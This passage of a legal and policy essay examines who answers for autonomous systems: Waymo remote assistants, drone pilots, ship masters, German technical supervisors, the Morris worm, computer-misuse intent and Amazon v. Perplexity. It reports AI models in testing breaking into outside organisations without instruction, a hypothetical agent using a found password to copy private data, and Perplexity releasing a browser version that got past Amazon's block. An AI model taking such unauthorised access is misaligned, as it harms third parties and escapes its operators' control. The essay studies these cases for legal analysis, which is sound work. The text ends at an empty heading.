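Markey's office uses the case to ask whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither explanation fits the facts well. Waymo's staff without US licences are in the Philippines, and the NTSB had placed this assistant in Michigan four weeks before Markey's report. The car and the bus were both standing still, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown the same thing. The NTSB has not published a reason, but the assistant may have seen a poor image, misunderstood the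 question or been careless.

This mistake was separate from an earlier fault in Waymo's software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes how some cars stopped for a school bus and then moved off too early. Software released in August 2025 had classified them as blocking the bus, so they moved to get out of its way. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, eight weeks before the Novi assistant gave the answer.

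NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after the update, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. The agency has yet to determine what caused the later incidents, so nobody outside Waymo can tell how many involved an assistant. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

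The NTSB has added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). The NTSB's account of the January incident is still preliminary and does not include a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

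### Can one answer make someone a driver?

Waymo told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that a remote assistant's information is "just one additional input" to the car. Koopman replied in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an accelerator pedal is also just one input, since a modern car's computer weighs its signal along with many others. The person pressing the pedal is still considered the driver.

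Koopman develops the point in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* with a thought experiment about a trolley on a fixed path, where a person only has to stop and go at traffic lights. Someone on board working two pedals is clearly the driver. Koopman moves this person to an office with a video feed, then replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons. Next, software handles the lights while the person supervises. After that, the person connects only when the software cannot tell whether a light is red or green, and pressing "go" signals a machine-learning system trained to start moving in response. Finally, the company changes only the job title, to "remote assistant". Koopman sees no step at which the person obviously stopped being the driver, apart from the company's saying so.

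Small steps can still add up to a real difference, and the step where the person stops watching the trolley all the time matters a good deal. After that, they cannot notice a danger by themselves, and it would be unfair to blame them for a red light when the software sent them no question about it. This does not defeat Koopman's argument, because he treats the person as the driver only while they are connected.

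His shorter formula in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* is harder to defend. It treats anyone whose input "proximately causes a mishap" as in some sense a driver. A passenger who wrongly tells a human driver that the road is clear on the left may well cause a crash, but we still call the person at the wheel the driver, because that person could have looked.

Waymo's defence is that the car's own sensors also monitor the road, and its software can reject any suggestion it assesses as unsafe. Waymo checks that this works in every software release. The defence is a good one for a suggested path, because the sensors can detect a cyclist in the way and the software can wait, as it did in Waymo's example.

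The question on East Oltorf Street was different because the car had not settled the answer for itself, and the software had little to check the remote assistant's answer against. Once the software accepted that this was not a school bus with active signals, it no longer had that reason to stay where it was, and presumably nothing in the road ahead gave it another. It could still have rejected the advice if it had detected a child in front of the car, but that ability did not ensure that it followed the school bus rule, which exists to protect children whom drivers don't see in time.

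So the case favours Koopman, though the car might have gone without the assistant's answer. It stopped, asked, received "No" and went, which looks like cause and effect, but other Waymo cars had moved off past school buses because of their own software, and most requests end without any human answer. Koopman argues in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* that asking would be a waste of time if the answer could not change what the car did. That shows that answers matter in general, but it does not prove that this answer changed what the car did.

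Waymo could largely settle the dispute by publishing how often its cars act against the answer they receive. "Advice" is a fair description if they often do, but if they hardly ever do, the assistant is making the decision. Markey asked for a similar figure, the proportion of sessions in which human input changes the car's driving plan, but Waymo withheld it in its letter as a trade secret.

Koopman has since replaced the choice between driver and assistant with six roles. The Novi assistant fits the one he calls the Decider, who makes a decision when the system requests one but does not monitor the vehicle. A Decider must take reasonable care over that decision and is responsible for nothing else. This role describes the school-bus case better than "driver" or "assistant" does.

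The assistant was the only person connected with the car that morning who was in a position to prevent the violation as it happened. The car was stationary, the question was on the assistant's screen, and answering "Yes" or looking for longer would probably have kept the car stopped. Correcting a wrong "No" would have been much harder, because an assistant who has answered returns to the pool and may already be dealing with another car.

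Waymo had more control beforehand. It wrote the question, trained the assistant and decided that one answer was enough to release the car. It could have required a second opinion whenever the first answer would send a car past a possible school bus. It also measures assistants by "correctness and handling time", which gives them a reason to hurry. Koopman warns against making scapegoats of people whose employers put them where mistakes are inevitable. Under the Texas rule, any ticket for 12 January would go to Waymo as the car's owner.

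The assistant's status would matter more if the car had hit a child. Koopman worries that if nobody was driving, no person made a mistake, and the family would be left with only a product defect claim. He goes too far in writing that companies are immune to negligence suits over their technology, because a company can be careless in how it trains its staff or words its questions. The family also shouldn't need to show that the assistant was driving. A flagger who waves traffic into a trench is careless without driving any of the cars, and a court could treat an assistant's careless "No" the same way. The claim against Waymo would be more complicated if the answer had come from the Philippines, where Waymo oversees its assistants through outside vendors and could argue that the careless person was not its employee.

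## Remote pilots, ship masters and technical supervisors who must be able to step in

The US statutes on driverless cars name an owner or a company without requiring that anyone be able to stop the car. Rules for small drones, autonomous ships and Germany's driverless vehicles name an individual who must be able to step in. These rules differ on what that person must be able to do, how many machines one person may oversee, and what happens when the radio link fails.

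### One pilot, one drone, within sight

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates most commercial drones under 55 pounds through eCFR's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), part of the online edition of US federal regulations. Each flight needs a remote pilot in command with an FAA certificate. Under eCFR's *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command* (2016), this person is "directly responsible for" the operation and has final authority over it. The pilot also "must have the ability to direct" the drone so that it complies with the rules, and must be able to take over immediately if someone without a certificate is at the controls.

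The National Academies explain that even a preprogrammed flight needs a control link, because the remote pilot must be able to take command to avoid a collision or give way to another aircraft.

Two further rules make it realistic for the pilot to step in. The pilot, or a visual observer working with the pilot, must be able to see the drone throughout the flight with no aid except glasses or contact lenses. Nobody may pilot or observe more than one drone at a time. Both rules help people notice problems sooner, which matters because a drone may fly at up to 100 mph and can travel 440 feet while the pilot looks away for three seconds. Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* explains that swarms, such as the drones in a light show, need an FAA waiver.

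The pilot must check the control link before take-off and ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard after a loss of control "for any reason". The rules leave the method open. Many drones fly back to their launch point when the signal drops, and the pilot can't intervene from then on, so meeting this duty depends on what the pilot arranged beforehand, such as a return route that avoids crowds.

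If a drone fails because of a hidden defect, its pilot has violated the rule requiring the ability to direct the drone, if that rule is read literally, even though nothing the pilot did caused the failure. The pilot could have refused to fly the drone only if something had alerted them to the defect.

### From a pilot to a company

Requiring one pilot per drone, within sight of it, doesn't suit a delivery firm with a large fleet. In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules, Part 108, for flights beyond visual line of sight. According to Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here*, the operator, which here means the company, would be primarily responsible for ensuring that its crews are qualified. The FAA would no longer certify each remote pilot in the traditional way.

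The company would appoint an operations supervisor and flight coordinators. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* says a coordinator would have "tactical oversight" of the aircraft and could monitor several drones at once, but a deliberately simple interface would limit their control. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that coordinators would send high-level commands through automated systems rather than fly the drones directly. Industry groups objected that this effectively rules out manual control.

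The objection has some force, since a coordinator who can only choose from a short menu of commands has less power than a Part 107 pilot. The short menu may still be the better design for someone supervising several drones, because a person who starts steering one drone stops watching the others. This limit also makes it harder to blame the coordinator for a collision and easier to justify holding the company responsible.

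The proposed Part 108 rule would also shift some of the work of avoiding collisions to other pilots. A drone flown under Part 107 must yield to every other aircraft. Under Part 108, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to yield to the drone (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA reopened public comments on this point in January 2026.

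On 3 December 2026, the final rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, which had received it on 10 July. Congress set a deadline of 7 December for issuing the rule. The FAA had published the proposal 11 months late. Until a final rule takes effect, companies that fly drones beyond visual line of sight depend on the patchwork of waivers and exemptions that DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes.

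### A ship's master who may be ashore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. It took effect on 1 July, but governments may choose whether to apply it. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives July 2030 as the latest expected date for adopting a mandatory version, which would enter into force in January 2032. Below, "must" refers to what a ship needs to do to comply with the voluntary code.

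Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, every such ship has a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times and has "the means to intervene when necessary". The master may be on board or in a remote operations centre, an office from which staff can run some or all of the ship's functions. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time. The navigation software can't use a voyage plan until the master has approved it.

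If anyone is on board, the master must be there too. The drafters presumably meant crew and technicians, not people rescued from the sea by an empty ship. The code also requires a way for rescued people to talk to the operations centre, and a master ashore could hardly join them.

The code requires the centre to have a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Its staff must meet at least the international qualification standards for seafarers and have extra training in remote work. They must be able to see whether the link is working, which systems they can control and which place has control, since two may not have it at once. The override must be simple and independent of the system it overrides, and it must let someone take control immediately. A master who takes over a ship must first have enough time to understand its situation.

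A ship's master usually has more time to step in than a car driver does. Two ships two nautical miles apart, approaching head-on at 12 knots each, will meet in five minutes. If the autonomous ship needs two of those minutes to turn far enough (an invented figure), the master has three minutes to notice the alert, understand it and give the order. A master who is busy with another ship could easily need all three.

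Even so, the code doesn't cap the number of ships per master. A centre that runs several ships needs a staffing plan approved by the authorities that set each ship's minimum crew, and adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may reopen the approval. When an emergency alarm sounds, dedicated staff, including the master, must be able to control the ship until the emergency is over. One master could hardly do that for two ships with emergencies at the same time, so an authority that took the provision seriously would have reason to require a second master.

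If the link fails, the ship may have to enter a "fallback state", a condition that its designers planned and the authorities can test. In this state, the ship must avoid harm to people, other ships and the sea. It might drop anchor, for example, and the code requires its anchors to work automatically or by remote command.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act, the Straßenverkehrsgesetz, in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The act requires each vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can switch off the autonomous driving function and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor is not the driver and doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously.

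If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle can pass only by crossing a solid line, the vehicle stops in as safe a place as possible, turns on its hazard lights and sends the supervisor a proposed manoeuvre with data about the scene. The supervisor must assess the proposal and approve the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge it by and it would not endanger traffic. The vehicle's software must also check the manoeuvre and keep the vehicle stopped if going ahead would put people at risk.

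A supervisor in the position of the Waymo assistant in Novi would therefore have had a personal legal duty not to release the car based on a poor image.

The act doesn't specify how many seconds the supervisor has to respond. When the vehicle signals that someone should switch off the driving function, the supervisor must do so *unverzüglich*, which the German Civil Code defines as without culpable delay. The same standard applies to contacting the passengers once the vehicle has made its safe stop. Most of the timing problem falls on the vehicle's designers, because the vehicle must signal early enough for the supervisor to respond. It must also stop safely by itself if the radio link fails or someone breaks into it. As a result, the law seldom requires a supervisor to react in a split second.

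The act doesn't limit the number of vehicles per supervisor either. It requires the vehicle's keeper, roughly the person or company that runs it at their own expense, to ensure that someone supervises it and to buy insurance that also covers the supervisor. The keeper is generally liable for injuries even if nobody was at fault, so an injured cyclist can recover money without proving that the supervisor made a mistake.

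### The moral crumple zone

Naming a person who must be able to step in also creates someone convenient to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem and described it in a 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the moral and legal blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it.

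One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft and failed to recover. They made mistakes, but they were used to an aircraft that flew itself for most of a long flight, and they had to take over when its instruments were least reliable.

In the best-known criminal case, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver behind the wheel, with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled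 the car's factory-fitted emergency braking when its own software was driving.

Vasquez's case only partly fits Elish's idea. The NTSB found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. Vasquez could have intervened but didn't. The board also faulted Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about the inattention that sets in when automation usually works, but only Vasquez was criminally prosecuted. Elish's idea fits that uneven result better than it fits the conviction itself.

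Someone supervising from an office is more exposed to this kind of blame than Vasquez was, because they see less of the road or the sea and may have to handle several machines at once.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested how many missiles one person could supervise. In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel each monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles that flew themselves. They used two screens and redirected missiles to urgent new targets while handling secondary tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance drops markedly once people are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

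The figure of 16 doesn't apply to cars or ships, where the tasks are different. The participants also knew they would have to act, and the experiment did not test how well people cope with waiting hours for a problem, as a supervisor on a quiet night may have to. The share of time a person is busy is a more useful measure because it can be calculated for any job.

Even a supervisor who never tires will fall behind. Suppose questions from driverless vehicles reach one supervisor at random moments, and each takes two minutes on average to deal with. If *b* is the share of the time the supervisor is busy, and handling times vary a good deal (technically, if they follow an exponential distribution), queueing theory gives:

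**average wait before the supervisor starts = average handling time × b ÷ (1 − b)**

| Questions per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute |
| 21 | 70% | 4 minutes 40 seconds |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |

Going from 10 questions to 27 multiplies the wait by 18. Real questions also arrive in clusters, as Waymo's did when San Francisco's traffic lights went out, which makes the waits longer. Even the average wait at 70 per cent is too long for a ship with three minutes to spare.

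### Does the duty create the ability?

A legal duty to intervene doesn't make supervisors able to do so if they can change neither the machine nor their workload. When an employer adds a thirtieth car to a supervisor's screen, the supervisor has the same legal duties but is less able to fulfill them. If the car then causes damage, the duty mainly helps to identify someone to blame.

Personal responsibility could still do some good. A drone pilot who may lose a certificate has a reason to turn down a job with unreliable equipment, and an employee with a personal duty can cite it when disagreeing with a manager. How much this helps depends on the person's bargaining power, so it probably helps an experienced ship's master more than a newly hired night-shift supervisor.

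Duties work better when they bind the people who build the machines and staff the control rooms. The German requirement that a vehicle stop by itself when the link fails protects everyone, including the supervisor, even if the supervisor isn't paying attention. The ship code's requirement of an independent override gives similar protection. Remote operators must also try out the systems in realistic conditions before the authorities certify them, which comes closer than anything in the German act to checking that the named person can do the job.

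The simplest way to keep supervisors able to step in is to limit how many machines each one oversees, as Part 107 does with its limit of one. Where that is too strict, a regulator could require a company to measure how long its supervisors take to respond when several machines need help at once. The regulator could then approve only as many machines as they can handle in time. If the company exceeded that number, an investigator would have good reason to look at the company before the supervisor.

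## The Morris worm and programs that go further than their author meant

A drone pilot or a ship's master has a control link to the machine, but Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, had no reliable way to stop the program he released in 1988. It spread much faster than he expected, and prosecutors charged him under the US law against computer break-ins. In this area of law, the operator is the person who gains access to a computer without permission. On appeal, the judges had to decide how much of what the program did Morris had to have intended to be guilty.

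### One copy in seven

Morris wanted to show how weak the early internet's security was. He wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. On 2 November he released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide its origin. *United States v. Morris* (1991), an opinion of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how the plan went wrong.

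Several copies on one computer would slow it down and give the worm away, so the program checked whether a computer already had a copy. Morris worried that programmers would protect their computers by making them falsely answer "yes", so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. He also counted on people shutting down their computers every week or two, which would kill the copies on them.

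One in seven sounds cautious, but some simple arithmetic shows how little room it left. Suppose the worm has already reached every computer it can, and each computer shuts down once a week. On an average day, a seventh of the copies disappear. Each time a copy contacts another computer, it has a one-in-seven chance of making a new copy. For each existing copy, this gives:

**net new copies per day = (contacts per day − 1) ÷ 7**

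The number of copies therefore stays level only if each copy makes one contact a day. At a hypothetical rate of one contact an hour, each copy would add more than three a day, and the new copies would start copying too. Morris had underestimated the number of contacts, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or froze. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

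Morris soon noticed the problem and contacted a friend at Harvard. They eventually sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late. He failed the timing test because the command took too long to take effect. Before the release he had complete control, since he could have tried the worm on a few isolated machines or never released it.

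### What Morris had to intend

The statute punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the loss as well as the access, so the government had to prove that he meant to stop people using their computers. The government replied that it applied only to the access.

The judges agreed with the government, mainly because of how Congress had changed the text. The 1984 version had "knowingly" twice, once before the access and once before the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced it with "intentionally", which it put only before the access. Morris plausibly argued that other parts of the statute repeat the mental element only because they use a different one for each half. But the 1984 version had repeated the same word, so the repetition must have had some other purpose. A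 House committee report that called the offence "malicious damage" also supported Morris, but the judges gave it less weight than the statute's wording and structure.

Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his permission, since he had lawful accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The judges rejected this because he had designed the worm to enter computers where he had no account. They upheld his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

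The opinion assumes that the worm's break-ins were Morris's own, although he had not picked the computers one by one. He had built the program to enter computers without permission, and only the scale and the damage surprised him. The case is therefore a strong precedent against someone who intended a break-in but whose program did more harm than they meant, and a weak one when the break-in itself was unexpected.

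### The mental element today

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act still separates access from damage. These are the offences that matter most here, as the U.S. Code (2014) and a law-firm alert, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, set them out:

| Offence under section 1030 | What the person must intend or know at the start | What the person must intend about the damage |
|---|---|---|
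| (a)(2), obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation | No damage needed |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program or command | Intentional damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation | Reckless damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation | Nothing, if damage and loss result |

Being reckless means knowing of a serious risk and taking it without good reason. Morris's conduct would fall under (a)(5)(C) today. It might also fall under (a)(5)(B), because he had limited the copying to avoid crashing computers, which suggests that he knew of the danger.

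None of these offences covers reckless access. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer* lists intentional access as the first element, so a jury that reasonably doubts it must acquit, however reckless the defendant was about the damage. The *Morris* opinion quotes a Senate report showing that Congress meant to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access.

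In the UK, section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies to a person who "causes a computer to perform any function" with intent to secure access to a program or data. The access must be unauthorised, and the person must know this when they cause the function. The word "causes" fits AI agents well, because a user who starts one plainly causes a computer to do something. Section 3 also covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but they must know that the act they do or cause is unauthorised.

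### Three shopkeepers and a price list

Suppose Anita, Ben and Carol each run a small shop and use the same AI agent. One evening, each gives it a task involving the same wholesaler and goes to bed.

- Anita tells the agent to break into the wholesaler's system and copy its private price list.
- Ben asks for the lowest price the wholesaler might accept. He has twice caught the agent logging in to other firms' accounts without permission, and telling it to stop made no difference.
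- Carol has never had trouble with the agent and asks it to compare published prices.

In each case, the agent comes across an employee's password, logs in and copies the private list. It also overloads the wholesaler's database, which is down all morning.

| User | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Anita | Guilty of obtaining information, and of causing damage | Guilty under section 1 |
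| Ben | Probably not guilty, unless he wanted the break-in | Probably not guilty, unless he wanted the break-in |
| Carol | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Anita never touched the wholesaler's computer, but Morris never touched most of the computers his worm entered either. US federal law also punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. It is no defence under (a)(5)(C) that she did not mean to crash the database. In the UK, she committed the section 1 offence as soon as her instruction set a computer working. She would be guilty there even if the agent had refused, because the offence depends on what she intended, not whether anyone got in. In the US, she would be guilty of at most an attempt if the agent had refused.

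It makes no difference that Anita was asleep during the break-in. Under section 1, what counts is her knowledge when she gave the instruction.

Ben's case is the hard one. He foresaw a break-in but did not ask for one, so he was reckless about the access, and the US offences don't cover reckless access. A prosecutor could argue that he knew what would happen and so intended it. English courts allow a jury to find intent when a defendant foresaw a result as virtually certain.

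How well this works depends on how often the agent misbehaves. If it breaks into something on 49 nights out of 50, a jury would be easy to persuade. If it does so on one night in 50, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, over 100 nights, and 99.8 per cent over 300. Ben can then be almost sure that the agent will break in somewhere this year, but each evening's instruction carries only a 2 per cent risk. He would probably be acquitted, because the offence depends on what he intended and knew when he gave a particular instruction.

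Ben's position changes if he made a harmless-sounding request hoping the agent would break in, because he then intended the access. The two earlier incidents would be good evidence that he knew what he was asking for.

Carol neither intended nor foresaw the break-in. The agent cannot commit a crime, and its developer did not intend the break-in either. The wholesaler has lost the same list and the same morning's business as in Anita's case, but nobody is guilty. The wholesaler might still sue somebody for carelessness. A civil claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would be harder because it requires a violation of the act, which again raises the question of intent.

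If Carol reads what happened and then tells the agent to fetch next month's list too, she is no longer innocent and is in Anita's position. It is less clear whether she is guilty if she only leaves the agent logged in while she opens the shop. Criminal law seldom punishes a failure to act, though someone who has created a danger may have a duty to limit it.

### Cathedral and the invited break-in

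In October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral gave its AI agents an instruction rather like Anita's, but with an invitation. Anthropic rewards researchers for finding weaknesses in its security. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Cathedral's agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed limited access to its sales, human resources and IT systems, but said that the researchers had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

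The companies disagreed about how serious the break-in was and whether Cathedral had followed the rules. Anthropic accused Cathedral of not disclosing everything it had done, and Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Both attributed the break-in to Cathedral rather than to the agents, which was easy because Cathedral had sent the agents to find a way in.

The remaining question is authorisation, which depends on the programme's rules and would be the same if Cathedral's staff had typed every command themselves. If an agent had broken the rules on its own initiative, Cathedral could have made Carol's argument, but with less success, because a firm that builds agents to get past defences has good reason to expect them to go too far.

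Anthropic, the target, could also intervene to some extent. Its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking skills, and it believed it had confined them. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a commentary by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face and that they did so while looking for the answers to the test.

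The models carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days, according to Cohen and colleagues. OpenAI reportedly didn't notice at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), and Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. OpenAI had control beforehand, as Morris did, but unlike him it didn't know there was something to stop.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Two of the organisations had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

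Both companies had told their models to break into computers, as Anita did, but only into test targets. Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could still call it reckless to switch off safeguards and leave a capable model with some outside connection. They cite *Morris* and a 2021 case against Porsche, in which a judge allowed a claim over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car's system. But Morris meant to get into other people's computers, and Porsche meant to reach the car. Neither case shows how a prosecutor would prove intentional access to Hugging Face, which OpenAI apparently never meant its models to access.

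Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. An appeals court ruled on Perplexity's shopping agents in August 2026, but users had asked those agents to visit Amazon. Mishcon de Reya takes a similar view of UK law, saying that the intent section 1 requires appears to be missing.

No federal prosecutor had announced criminal charges over these intrusions by early December 2026. The FBI declined to comment on the Hugging Face case in July (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). The nearest thing to official US guidance is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to "illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order plainly covers Anita, but it doesn't help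 with Carol because the word "illegally" leaves the question of intent unresolved.

State officials and private lawyers have turned to civil law instead. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI objects that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has demanded documents under consumer-protection law.

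A lawsuit against OpenAI by the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology relies on California's hacking law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint also cites a new section of the state's Civil Code, in force since January, that prevents defendants from escaping a claim by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

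The new section stops OpenAI from arguing that the models, and not the company, broke in, but the non-profit must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly. A company can deny knowledge without blaming the AI. The complaint therefore also depends on the allegation, described in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. If the non-profit can prove that, OpenAI looks more like Ben than Carol.

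### Should it be a crime to release an agent recklessly?

Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the law, because it may not be an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system that then breaks into computers. An offence of reckless release would cover Ben and spare Carol, which seems fair. Ben could have switched to another agent or stopped using this one, so his case meets the Privy Council's requirement in *Lim Chin Aik* that there be something the defendant can do. Punishing negligence as well would be harsher, because a shopkeeper can't inspect an AI model and may not know what a careful user would check.

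Developers usually know more about their agents' failures than anyone else, because they test for them. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If knowing about such failures were enough for a conviction, a company that tested thoroughly would be at greater risk of conviction than one that avoided learning about them.

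A better offence would be based on the precautions a developer took, given what it knew or would have found with reasonable testing. Cohen and colleagues already advise companies, before reducing any safeguards, to record their risk assessment, the containment they rely on and who approved the test. Such a record protects a careful company and would also show a court who had the power to keep the agent confined.

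## Amazon v. Perplexity and who "accesses" a website

Shoppers asked Perplexity's AI agent to buy things for them on Amazon through their own accounts, whereas nobody asked OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent out, and in November 2025 it sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law prosecutors had used against Morris. A trial judge treated Perplexity as the one who had accessed Amazon's computers, but three appeals judges decided that the shopper had accessed them.

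### How the Assistant buys something

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and works much like Google Chrome. It includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can find and buy products when the user asks. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how it works, following the appeals judges' account. A purchase consists of many rounds like this one:

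1. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page in the user's browser.
2. The user's computer sends the screenshot to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers work out the next move and send back an instruction, such as to click a particular button.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser.
5. The browser contacts Amazon, which sends back the next page.

Amazon's servers exchange data only with the user's browser. Perplexity's servers receive pictures of Amazon's pages and choose what to click, but they never connect to Amazon.

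Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical blog post, explains why such an agent can shop as the user. After a customer logs in, the website recognises them by cookies, small pieces of data that it stores in the browser. An agent working in the same browser uses the same cookies, so its requests look to the site like the customer's own. The AI model doesn't need the password.

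Much of the dispute concerned the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser contacting a website. Comet sent the same string as Chrome, so Amazon could not tell the Assistant from a person. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay in the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

Browsers have long copied each other's user-agent strings because some websites switch off features for unfamiliar browsers. Chrome's own string includes the names Mozilla and Safari. This explains why Comet would resemble Chrome while a person is using it, but it is a weaker reason for sending no extra label while the agent is shopping. Perplexity had a stronger reason to omit the label, since Amazon wanted it in order to block the agent.

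### A year of warnings

Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity's chief executive, gives Amazon's account of the warnings. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the shop until the two companies reached terms. It released Comet the following July. In early August, Amazon noticed the Assistant shopping and asked Perplexity to identify it, but Perplexity refused. Amazon then added a technical block, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that bypassed it.

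Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). On 2 October Perplexity made Comet free to everyone, after first limiting it to subscribers paying $200 a month. Kaba's letter of 31 October gave Perplexity until the afternoon of 3 November to comply, and Amazon sued on 4 November. Amazon called Comet's visits a trespass that used "code rather than a lockpick", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying.

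### The trial judge asks whose permission counts

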